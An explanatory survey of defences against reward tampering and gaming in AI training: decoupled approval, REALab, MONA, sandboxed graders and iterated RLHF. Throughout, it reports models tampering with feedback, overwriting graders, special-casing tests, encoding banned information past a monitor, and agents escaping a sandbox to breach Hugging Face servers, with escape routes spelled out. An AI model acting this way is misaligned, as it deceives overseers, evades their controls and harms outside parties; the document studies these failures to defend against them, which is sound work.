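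Approval alone doesn't prevent tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user becomes easier to satisfy and the ratings go up. An assistant that learns from approval has the same incentive whenever an action can change the user's judgement of that action.

### Asking about a different action

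*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* proposes to separate the action the agent takes from the action the overseer judges. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and asks the overseer about it. By chance this may be the same action.
3. The overseer answers, but if the agent has just tampered with the feedback, the agent may receive a different number.
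4. The update changes the probability of the action the agent asked about, not the one it carried out.

Take an agent that chooses between "work" and "tamper" with equal probability. The overseer gives work an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but carrying out the tampering makes every answer read 10. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Action carried out | Action asked about | Answer received |
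|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 10 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

An ordinary agent always asks about the action it has just carried out, so it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the average answer is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 for working and (0 + 10)/2 = 5.0 for tampering, so the agent learns to work. Tampering still inflates the answers, but for both actions.

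The agent could also get an untampered answer by asking the overseer about each action before carrying it out. But then it would have to wait for a person at every step. With decoupled approval the overseer can answer later.

In this example, the advantage of working is only 0.5, while the true difference in approval is 1. If the agent tampers with probability p, the advantage is 1 − p, because the answers are informative only when the agent has not tampered. An agent that tampers 99 percent of the time therefore gets a very weak learning signal, and one that always tampers gets none.

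The paper's guarantee covers a milder kind of tampering, which adds the same amount c to every answer and doesn't overwrite it. If δ(k) is the true approval of the action k that the agent asked about, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The agent draws the two actions independently, so c is independent of k and the last term splits into two factors. The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and raising some of them lowers others. The update is therefore the same as it would have been without tampering. In the example, adding 10 gives averages of 6 and 5, and the difference is 1 however often the agent tampers.

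### Tampering that favours itself

All this assumes that tampering affects the answers about every action equally. The paper calls an action self-aggrandising if it raises the answers about itself in particular. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good.

In a variant of the example, tampering makes only the answers about tampering read 10. Approval for working is then always 1. Approval for tampering is 10 when the agent has just tampered and 0 when it has not, for an average of 5, so the agent learns to tamper despite the decoupling.

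The result depends on how often the agent initially tampers. If it tampers with probability p, the average answer about tampering is 10p, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 0.1. An agent that starts out tampering 5 percent of the time would still learn to work. The paper suggests that a guarantee of this kind may be possible when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but doesn't prove one. A larger distortion would lower the threshold, so if the answer were 1,000, the agent would have to tamper less than once in a thousand steps.

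Independence is also easy to lose by accident. A Q-learning agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value, so during a period when it prefers tampering, it will usually both tamper and ask about tampering. Most of the answers about tampering are therefore inflated, while most of the answers about working are not. The paper corrects for this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent was unlikely to ask about. In a simple test where tampering added 10 to the answers, the agent favoured the desired action at least 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction and in 15 without it. An agent that asked about its own actions did not reach 80 percent in any run.

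### The REALab experiments

Most simulated worlds deliver the reward directly to the agent, so tampering is impossible. Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab, a 3D simulation in which physical objects provide the feedback. The distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor represents the current score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block distorts the score until the next reading, while moving the other distorts it permanently.

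In the main task, the agent walks around a room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. It can also open a door by standing on a sensor and collect a large apple worth 10, which ends the attempt. The researchers took the approval scores from a neural network they had trained on a version of the task with a secure reward. This overseer was not designed to discourage tampering. An attempt counted as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the correct score by more than 10.

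| Agent | Attempts with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from myopic optimisation. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The version that used a policy gradient method (the family that includes REINFORCE and PPO) tampered at the same rate as an agent that had nothing to gain by moving the blocks.

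The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector had caught all tampering when the researchers tested it on another agent. The agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of attempts.

Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, where the overseer had learned to disapprove of tampering. The approval agents tampered in 1 percent of attempts without decoupling and in 1 or 3 percent with it, compared with 68 percent for agents given ordinary reward. So decoupling matters most when the overseer can't recognise tampering.

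The approval agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge by hand. The questions would also be harder for people than for the network, because people would have to imagine the results of actions the agent never took. When a coding model is graded by tests, the tests can score a program only by running it, and the program may tamper with its own score as it runs. The overseer would have to judge the program by reading it, or run it somewhere it could do no damage.

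### MONA

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea of learning from approval to language-model agents. It targets multi-step reward gaming, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it.

Counting from the current step, ordinary training maximises the discounted return,

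r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

MONA drops the later rewards and uses

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with what comes next.

Suppose a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. The overseer gives thorough tests a score of 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8. The model's program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training without discounting adds the fraction of tests passed to the overseer's score, so thorough tests earn a total of 1.5 and trivial tests 1.8, and the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the overseer's scores, so the model learns to write thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that trivial tests are part of a scheme, as long as it scores them slightly lower.

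Scoring each step is not enough to get this result. Many developers reward individual steps but still train the model to maximise the sum of those rewards, which lets a later reward reinforce an earlier step. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary model and the MONA model the same rewards for each step, so only the treatment of later rewards differed.

### Three tests of MONA

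The first experiment used the two-step programming task. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but was not told to consider how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. On the same task, the MONA model called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen.

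Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers artificially lowered its starting performance by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve it.

The result also depended on the grader. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why models trained with MONA didn't also learn to write trivial tests, since these were correct. Lindner thought the grader probably slightly favoured more comprehensive tests, although nobody had asked it to. The researchers never tried a grader that scored only correctness. Such a grader would not have rewarded thorough tests over trivial ones, so the outcome would have depended on what the model tended to write before training.

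In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

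The ordinary model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

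The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still hinted at it instead of stating it. They suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject, which made hinting easier to learn than saying it openly.

In this scheme, MONA removes the model's incentive to plant a clue to nationality in the summary, but not its incentive to use one. Filan pointed out that a summary might reveal nationality by accident, and MONA would then reward the model for picking up the clue when it made its decision. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training.

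The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four gridworld where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. In the version with a neural network, the ordinary agent gamed the reward in 91.5 percent of attempts. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

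Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the blocking, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the exploit. But the approval scores in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which is much better guidance than most overseers could give. When the researchers added random errors to the scores, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well. Looking further ahead also made gaming more likely, though even with large errors there was a range of lookahead lengths at which the agent did well without gaming.

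A fourth experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the models didn't settle on it, so there was no gaming for MONA to prevent.

### What each method blocks

Decoupled approval is also myopic, so it shares MONA's protection against schemes that pay off later. The two methods differ in how they handle tampering within a single step:

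| Kind of gaming | MONA | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| An early step prepares a later reward, and the overseer sees no merit in that step | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive |
| One action raises the answers about all actions equally | No protection | Removes the incentive |
| One action raises only the answers about itself | No protection | Some protection while the action is rare |
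| One action looks better to the overseer than it is | No protection | No protection |

MONA does not rule out tampering when the opportunity is already present. The REALab agents that learned from approval without decoupling had no reason to prepare future opportunities to tamper, but they took the ones they met.

In MONA's programming experiment, the model also sometimes gamed the reward in one step, by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on long programs, which is a separate measure from MONA. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step gaming is usually easier to detect than multi-step gaming, because within one step the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and is less likely to reach situations that people don't understand.

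The protection therefore depends on what counts as a step. When METR tested o3, the model replaced the function that evaluated its work. If a model did this in one step of training and received its score in a later one, under MONA the score wouldn't reinforce the replacement, and the overseer would judge the replacement separately. If the whole attempt counted as a single step, MONA would offer no protection. Lindner told Filan that training a chatbot on human ratings of single responses is already much like MONA, and chatbots trained this way still learn to flatter their users.

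Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. An agent might work on a research problem for an hour before someone judged its approach, instead of working for a day and receiving a score for the result. The safe length depends on the model's abilities and on how well the overseer can judge an hour's work.

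### How far the overseer should look ahead

MONA needs an overseer who can tell which actions will be useful later. The obvious way to improve these judgements is to find out what actually happens, but that can bring the gaming back. If r_A were exactly the future reward that the agent could expect, MONA would learn the same behaviour as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from the safest to the least safe:

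1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer judges the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary training.

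They expect the second option to be right in many cases, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have come up with. They also used this option in the programming and loan experiments.

They tested something close to the fourth option in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned again to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because this swayed the frozen copy without needing a shared code. Ordinary training had produced a similar trick early on, before producing a scheme in which the model's two steps worked together.

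A prediction market could fail in the same way without anyone intending it. Traders might notice the hidden clue and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the reward would be high.

Richard Ngo had raised a related objection to myopic training in 2020, arguing that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. In Filan's retelling, an AI system is writing a book and the overseer reads the first paragraph. The overseer approves it because they foresee a book that sells well, but they don't notice that the book will be propaganda. The approval rewards the first step of a long-term scheme.

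Filan concluded that the danger is greatest when an overseer foresees that a step will lead to high reward but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the high reward won't reward the step for that reason, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. Lindner accepted this but thought such cases would be uncommon with a human overseer. Filan's counterexample was an agent that sets up a company or writes a program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that the company or program will probably reach the target, but not how. This seems a serious difficulty for agents that delegate work, because it is common to judge a delegate by its target.

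Approval could also come from a trained model, which would be cheaper than a person but would make mistakes of its own. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the gridworld, using simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to gaming. The best run had no gaming, but the agent did what the designers wanted in only 11.9 percent of attempts. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails at the task may also fail to game it. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath also confirmed the original contrast between 91.5 percent and zero, but did so using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released rather than by repeating their full training.

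### What approval may cost

An agent that learns only what its overseer approves of may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned that move.

Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Some openings that Go programs have discovered might be better examples, because people see the point of them only after playing out several more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program using approval based on a good amateur's judgement of each position, to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

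Theory gives a reason to expect some improvement. If r_A is the future reward that an expert would get after the agent's action, an agent that optimises the MONA objective perfectly will earn at least as much reward as the expert, because it can pick the best action at every step, while an imitator only copies the expert. But this result concerns measured reward, so it guarantees better work only if the reward is accurate.

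Lindner expects the advantage to be large in research, where it is much easier to recognise a good proposal than to think of one. But collecting the approval would probably cost more than the computation that MONA saves. MONA improved the model's work in the programming task, but there the model trained the ordinary way was gaming a poor reward. With an accurate reward, ordinary training would do better.

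In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of the time, because those models could do only limited harm and developers could still detect most gaming and correct the reward. Later that year, Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate the method on realistic tasks but hadn't managed to. When the project began, language-model agents were too weak to explore sensible strategies during training, and Lindner thought the experiments would be much easier with newer models.

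## Isolating the grader from the model

Decoupled approval and MONA change which scores an agent learns from. Developers of coding agents commonly use the simpler defence of putting the grader where the agent can't reach it. A model that overwrites the tests, as in the earlier example of a training step, gains only if the grader runs the overwritten files. If the grader runs an untouched copy somewhere else, the score depends only on the model's code, and the training update doesn't reinforce the overwriting.

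### From prompt to score

Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that mishandles leap years. Developers usually take such tasks from real open-source projects, so a correct repair already exists, often in public. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment with its own files and little or no access to anything outside. A well-protected task then goes as follows:

1. The developers prepare the files. They delete every copy of the correct repair, including the project's later history, so that the agent can't look up the answer.
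2. The agent reads the prompt and starts work. A firewall blocks the internet, apart from the connection to the model itself and perhaps a few approved sites. The agent can run its code and any visible tests, but these runs don't count towards the score.
3. The agent finishes and the sandbox shuts down, which stops any program the agent left running. The system copies out the files that the agent changed.
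4. The system applies the changes to a clean copy of the project and restores the official test files. This cancels any edits the agent made to them.
5. Each hidden test runs in a new environment, so that one test can't affect another. The environment receives the input, such as a date, but not the correct answer.
6. A separate program holds the correct answers. It compares them with the outputs and records the score.

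Much of this follows SplitBench, a system from *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026). Replacing the test files before grading is common elsewhere, for example in *InfraDev* (2026).

The fifth step matters even though the agent has gone by then, because its code still runs during the tests. METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 could write code that attacked the grader. Asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed. In another case, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Neither trick works if a barrier separates the agent's code from the correct answers and the comparison.

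Developers have had to close many smaller leaks. *Sandman* (2026) reports that an earlier agent used a configuration file to bypass the tests, so the system now leaves such files out of the agent's submission. *sudo L7* (2026), which uses an AI grader, ignores any instruction files the agent leaves behind. It also takes the grade from the grader's own output rather than from a file the agent could have modified.

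The design works only if the barrier has no flaw the model can find and the tests measure what the developers want.

### Answers left in the files

The first step is easy to get wrong because the copy of a project's version history used for training may include versions made after the bug was fixed. An agent can then find the fix with a single command, without using the network.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) shows how quickly training reinforces this. In one run, the developers left the history in place while training a 9-billion-parameter model. The model looked past the starting version in about 5 percent of attempts at step 10 and in 99 percent by step 200. Looking ahead raised the average reward by 0.30.

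*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives rates for three routes, measured before its developers blocked them:

| Route | Share of cases | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the version history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one version while the agent works |
| Editing the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Downloading the correct repair | 1.9% | Firewall |

Partial cleaning may not be enough. *AuraForge* (2026) first hid only the versions that contained the answer, but removed the entire history after agents pieced together what they needed from the rest. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models also took answers from installed copies of the project and leftover build files.

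Cleaning can also fail unnoticed. An earlier Arctic-SWE run had gone 240 steps before its developers discovered that the history was still there. They now check that the history is gone instead of trusting that the clean-up command worked. *One to More, More to One* (2026) goes further and discards any attempt for which the cleaning failed.

### How much the barriers block

Each barrier protects against a particular kind of gaming. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this on three machine-learning tasks in which an agent had to improve a model's score on held-out test data. A scripted attacker tried both to alter the scoring code and to read the test data during training. Scoring with a clean copy of the code stopped the first attack every time but never the second. Blocking access to the test data did the reverse, and only the two together stopped both.

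When small language models replaced the script, they altered the scoring code in half of all attempts and never touched the test data. That rate is an average across two agent designs, so one design may have made most of the alterations.

Tests that the agent can read but not change are a common compromise. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests to contradict the written task, so any attempt that passes must have gamed them. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of one set of these tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero, since an agent is unlikely to guess a wrong answer it has never seen. It also lowered performance on the original tasks, because honest agents use tests to find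 their mistakes.

Letting a model see the grader may also encourage gaming. METR found that o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and about 30 percent on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR's staff read every RE-Bench run in the affected groups of tasks but relied on another model to pick out suspicious HCAST runs, so they may also have missed more gaming on HCAST.

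*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the data. The ordinary set-up followed common practice by keeping the grading scripts near the agent's files. A hardened set-up protected those scripts, restricted which files the agent could read and checked each step more strictly. With these changes, gaming fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The gaming figures are lower bounds, because the detection rules cover only known kinds of exploit.

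Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding any new shortcuts, and all 13 models gamed the reward more often. For o3, the rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Models may therefore make many more attempts to bypass a barrier on hard tasks than on the easy ones where it seemed adequate.

### What the tests don't check

*Sandman* notes, "A working sandbox can still host invalid tests." Even if the barrier is perfect and the agent can't change the tests, see the answers or reach the internet, it can still earn a full score with bad code when the tests don't catch what is wrong with it.

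Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 180 of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks in a sandbox with no network access. The model passed 39 of them, each time by adding a special case to its program for the input with the wrong expected answer. None of these attempts left an altered test file behind, so restoring the official files would not have changed the results. A second set of tests, hidden from the model and consistent with the written task, exposed the special cases.

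Hidden tests also have gaps. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) acknowledges one in a task it released. A program could treat one particular input as a special case and still get full marks, because none of the hidden tests uses that input.

A flawed shortcut can pass hidden tests by chance. If it gives wrong results for 2 percent of inputs and the grader uses 50 hidden tests chosen at random, the chance that it passes all of them is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. If the tests stay the same throughout training, a shortcut that passes once will pass every time, and training will keep reinforcing it. More tests help only if they cover the kind of input on which the shortcut fails. Tests of whether a program gives correct results also don't measure whether the code is readable or secure.

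In 2.5 percent of cases, the LEGO-RL grader applied the correct repair itself, so the score did not depend on the agent's work. Isolating the grader would not have fixed this.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known failure of this kind of barrier happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the models without its product safeguards to see what they could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service that they all shared.

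According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs had begun in May to leave notes for one another in this service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 5 July, after the service went down, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

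The next day, agents exploited another unknown flaw in the service to get around the network controls and back onto the internet. By 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

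OpenAI describes this as reward gaming, in which agents looked online for the evaluation's solutions instead of solving the tasks. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, differed somewhat, concluding that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. By then, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task, but they believed that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

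As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check. If they are right about the motive, keeping the grader's workings secret gave the agents something to search for instead of deterring them.

The tasks made the problem worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that can't earn the reward honestly have the most reason to test the barrier, so removing impossible tasks also helps protect the grader.

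OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to leaks during training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a way into the environment where the library was stored, copied the code and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the research model's training runs.

There is some evidence that a good barrier during training, besides protecting the score, keeps a model from learning to exploit what it blocks. In one experiment on one model, *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked the model from looking up answers in version histories throughout training. When the block was later removed, the model's score fell slightly. The paper suggests that the model had never learned to use such answers well.

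### Openings that the agent needs

In a smaller case in August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that makes tools for training agents, wanted a task that every model would fail. Its researchers put a code word in a public software project, then gave agents an earlier version of the project that didn't contain the word. They removed the later history and turned off web access. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Kimi K3, and in one run GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the correct word.

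Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* explains how this was possible. An "offline" sandbox still needs a connection to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers. Those servers can fetch material from the web, and the agent used this to find the project online. It looked only at public pages, and the prompt had told it to keep investigating until it had firm evidence. But many evaluations relied on the same kind of set-up. Prime Intellect and Meridian Labs, which maintains another widely used testing tool, have since released fixes that also restrict what the model's servers may fetch.

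In both incidents, the agents got out through something they needed for their work. At OpenAI it was the source of software packages, and at Prime Intellect it was the connection to the model. SplitBench has similar openings, one to the model provider and one to approved sites. Developers can filter these openings, but they can't close the connection to a model that runs elsewhere.

Some barriers fail without the agent doing anything clever. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment.

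### Stronger models and the case for isolation

A barrier that has stopped every model tested so far may not stop others. The Prime Intellect set-up might have seemed secure if the researchers had tried only the other two models, and OpenAI's repaired package service held for about a day. Models may also learn about hidden tests. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model using its intermediate submissions to extract information about them. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

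Developers can use AI to look for flaws before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to search for exploits and found many that the developers' clean-up had missed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that repairs made by weaker models also reduced gaming by stronger ones. Neither result guarantees that the next model will find no exploits.

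OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and recommended using several independent controls so that an agent would have to defeat them all. This helps only if the controls are independent, and two firewalls that trust the same package service are not, because a flaw in that service affects both.

Isolation is still worthwhile despite these failures, because its basic forms require few resources. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which proposes reducing gaming by intervening in a model's internal activity, concedes that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, full protection added about 2 percent to the running time when the agent made no changes. Locking the scoring code added 25 to 31 percent with language models, partly because they triggered more evaluations. The drop from 6.5 to 0.8 percent in Thaman's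 study came from measures that any developer could adopt.

A barrier also makes attempts at cheating easier to detect, because a blocked attempt can leave a record. In an open environment, an agent that reads an answer file may leave no sign of it in its final work. Atinafu and Cohen's system logs every denied attempt to read the test data, and *sudo L7* flags signs of tampering such as a modified grader. Ghosh kept a log that the agent couldn't edit. Although the final files showed nothing unusual, the log revealed three attempts in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had disabled a test, run it and then put it back.

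Telling the agent about the log may also help. In Ghosh's study, adding "This session is recorded." to the instructions cut gaming from 22 of 60 tasks to 6. This may not work for every model, since METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one RE-Bench task.

Logs are useful only if people read them and act. OpenAI had an alert almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, but let the evaluation continue. Anthropic found its three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts after the event, and later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had left out. When a log reveals an exploit, METR recommends that developers consider repairing the scoring function instead of punishing the model.

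## Repairing the reward as exploits appear

A barrier around the grader keeps a model from interfering with its score, but it doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. Someone has to find and fix those mistakes, ideally before training has repeatedly reinforced behaviour that exploits them.

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the reward function could itself be an agent, which would do part of this repair. In ordinary training, a potentially powerful agent looks for any way to get a high score, while the reward function is fixed and can't respond. A reward agent could look for cases that the learner rated highly but a person would not, though it would have to be, in some sense, more powerful than the learner.

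Developers now approximate this by dividing the work. The policy exposes flaws by exploiting them, people or other models judge the results, and developers then retrain the reward model or rewrite the tests. Some researchers also train a separate model just to look for flaws.

### Why a fixed reward model fails

A reward model learns from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer y a score R(y), and training adjusts the scores so that

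P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y₁) − R(y₀)))

fits people's choices. If two answers score 3 and 1, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer the first one 88 percent of the time.

The answers in these comparisons usually come from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then leads the policy to write answers unlike any that people compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that good average accuracy doesn't help much here because optimisation concentrates on the answers whose scores are most inflated.

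Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every good answer. The reward model still looks almost perfect on randomly chosen answers. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest score is kept. The chance of keeping a flawed answer is 1 percent when n = 10 and 63 percent when n = 1,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

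The curves had a simple shape. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score, counted from its starting value, was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on things such as the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, numbers chosen only for illustration, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the whole gain has gone.

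Larger policies gained less from this optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

More data helps, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the number of comparisons to the scaling law. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. A developer could use such a law to estimate how far a given set of comparisons will support optimisation. But the law describes agreement with another model, and a developer working with people has no gold score to fit it to.

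### Judging the new answers

The obvious repair is to collect comparisons on the answers the policy writes now. This is called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and each round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, pick the better answer.
3. Developers train a new reward model on these comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
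4. They optimise the policy against the new reward model, then return to the first step.

In the earlier example, a thousand comparisons of the initial policy's answers would contain about two flawed answers, too few to change the reward model much. If 63 percent of the new policy's answers have the flaw, about 470 of the next thousand comparisons will pair a flawed answer with a sound one. Suppose the old reward model scores the flawed answer 3 and the sound one 1. When people choose the sound answer, the training loss is −log 0.12, or about 2.1, compared with 0.13 if the scores were reversed, so training strongly lowers the flawed answer's score.

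This works only if the comparisons include sound answers. If the policy used the exploit every time, both answers in every pair would contain it, and people's choices would give no information about it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether the loop removes over-optimisation, only postpones it or produces it again in new forms. They trained for four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran most settings eight times.

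Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the proxies came closer to the gold model. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after the third round. Every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

The choice of which comparisons to keep and the choice of where to start the policy each round both made a large difference. Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked much better than alternatives such as keeping only the latest ones, though training the reward model then takes more compute with every round. Restarting the policy from the model as it was before reinforcement learning was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Starting from the latest policy, or from a blend of old and new parameters, often failed to undo early over-optimisation, since the policy may already have learned an exploit by the time a corrected reward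 stops reinforcing it.

The models were very small, and the gold model's preferences defined the true reward. The experiment therefore shows how well the loop corrects a reward model trained on too little data, but it can't show what happens when the judge is wrong.

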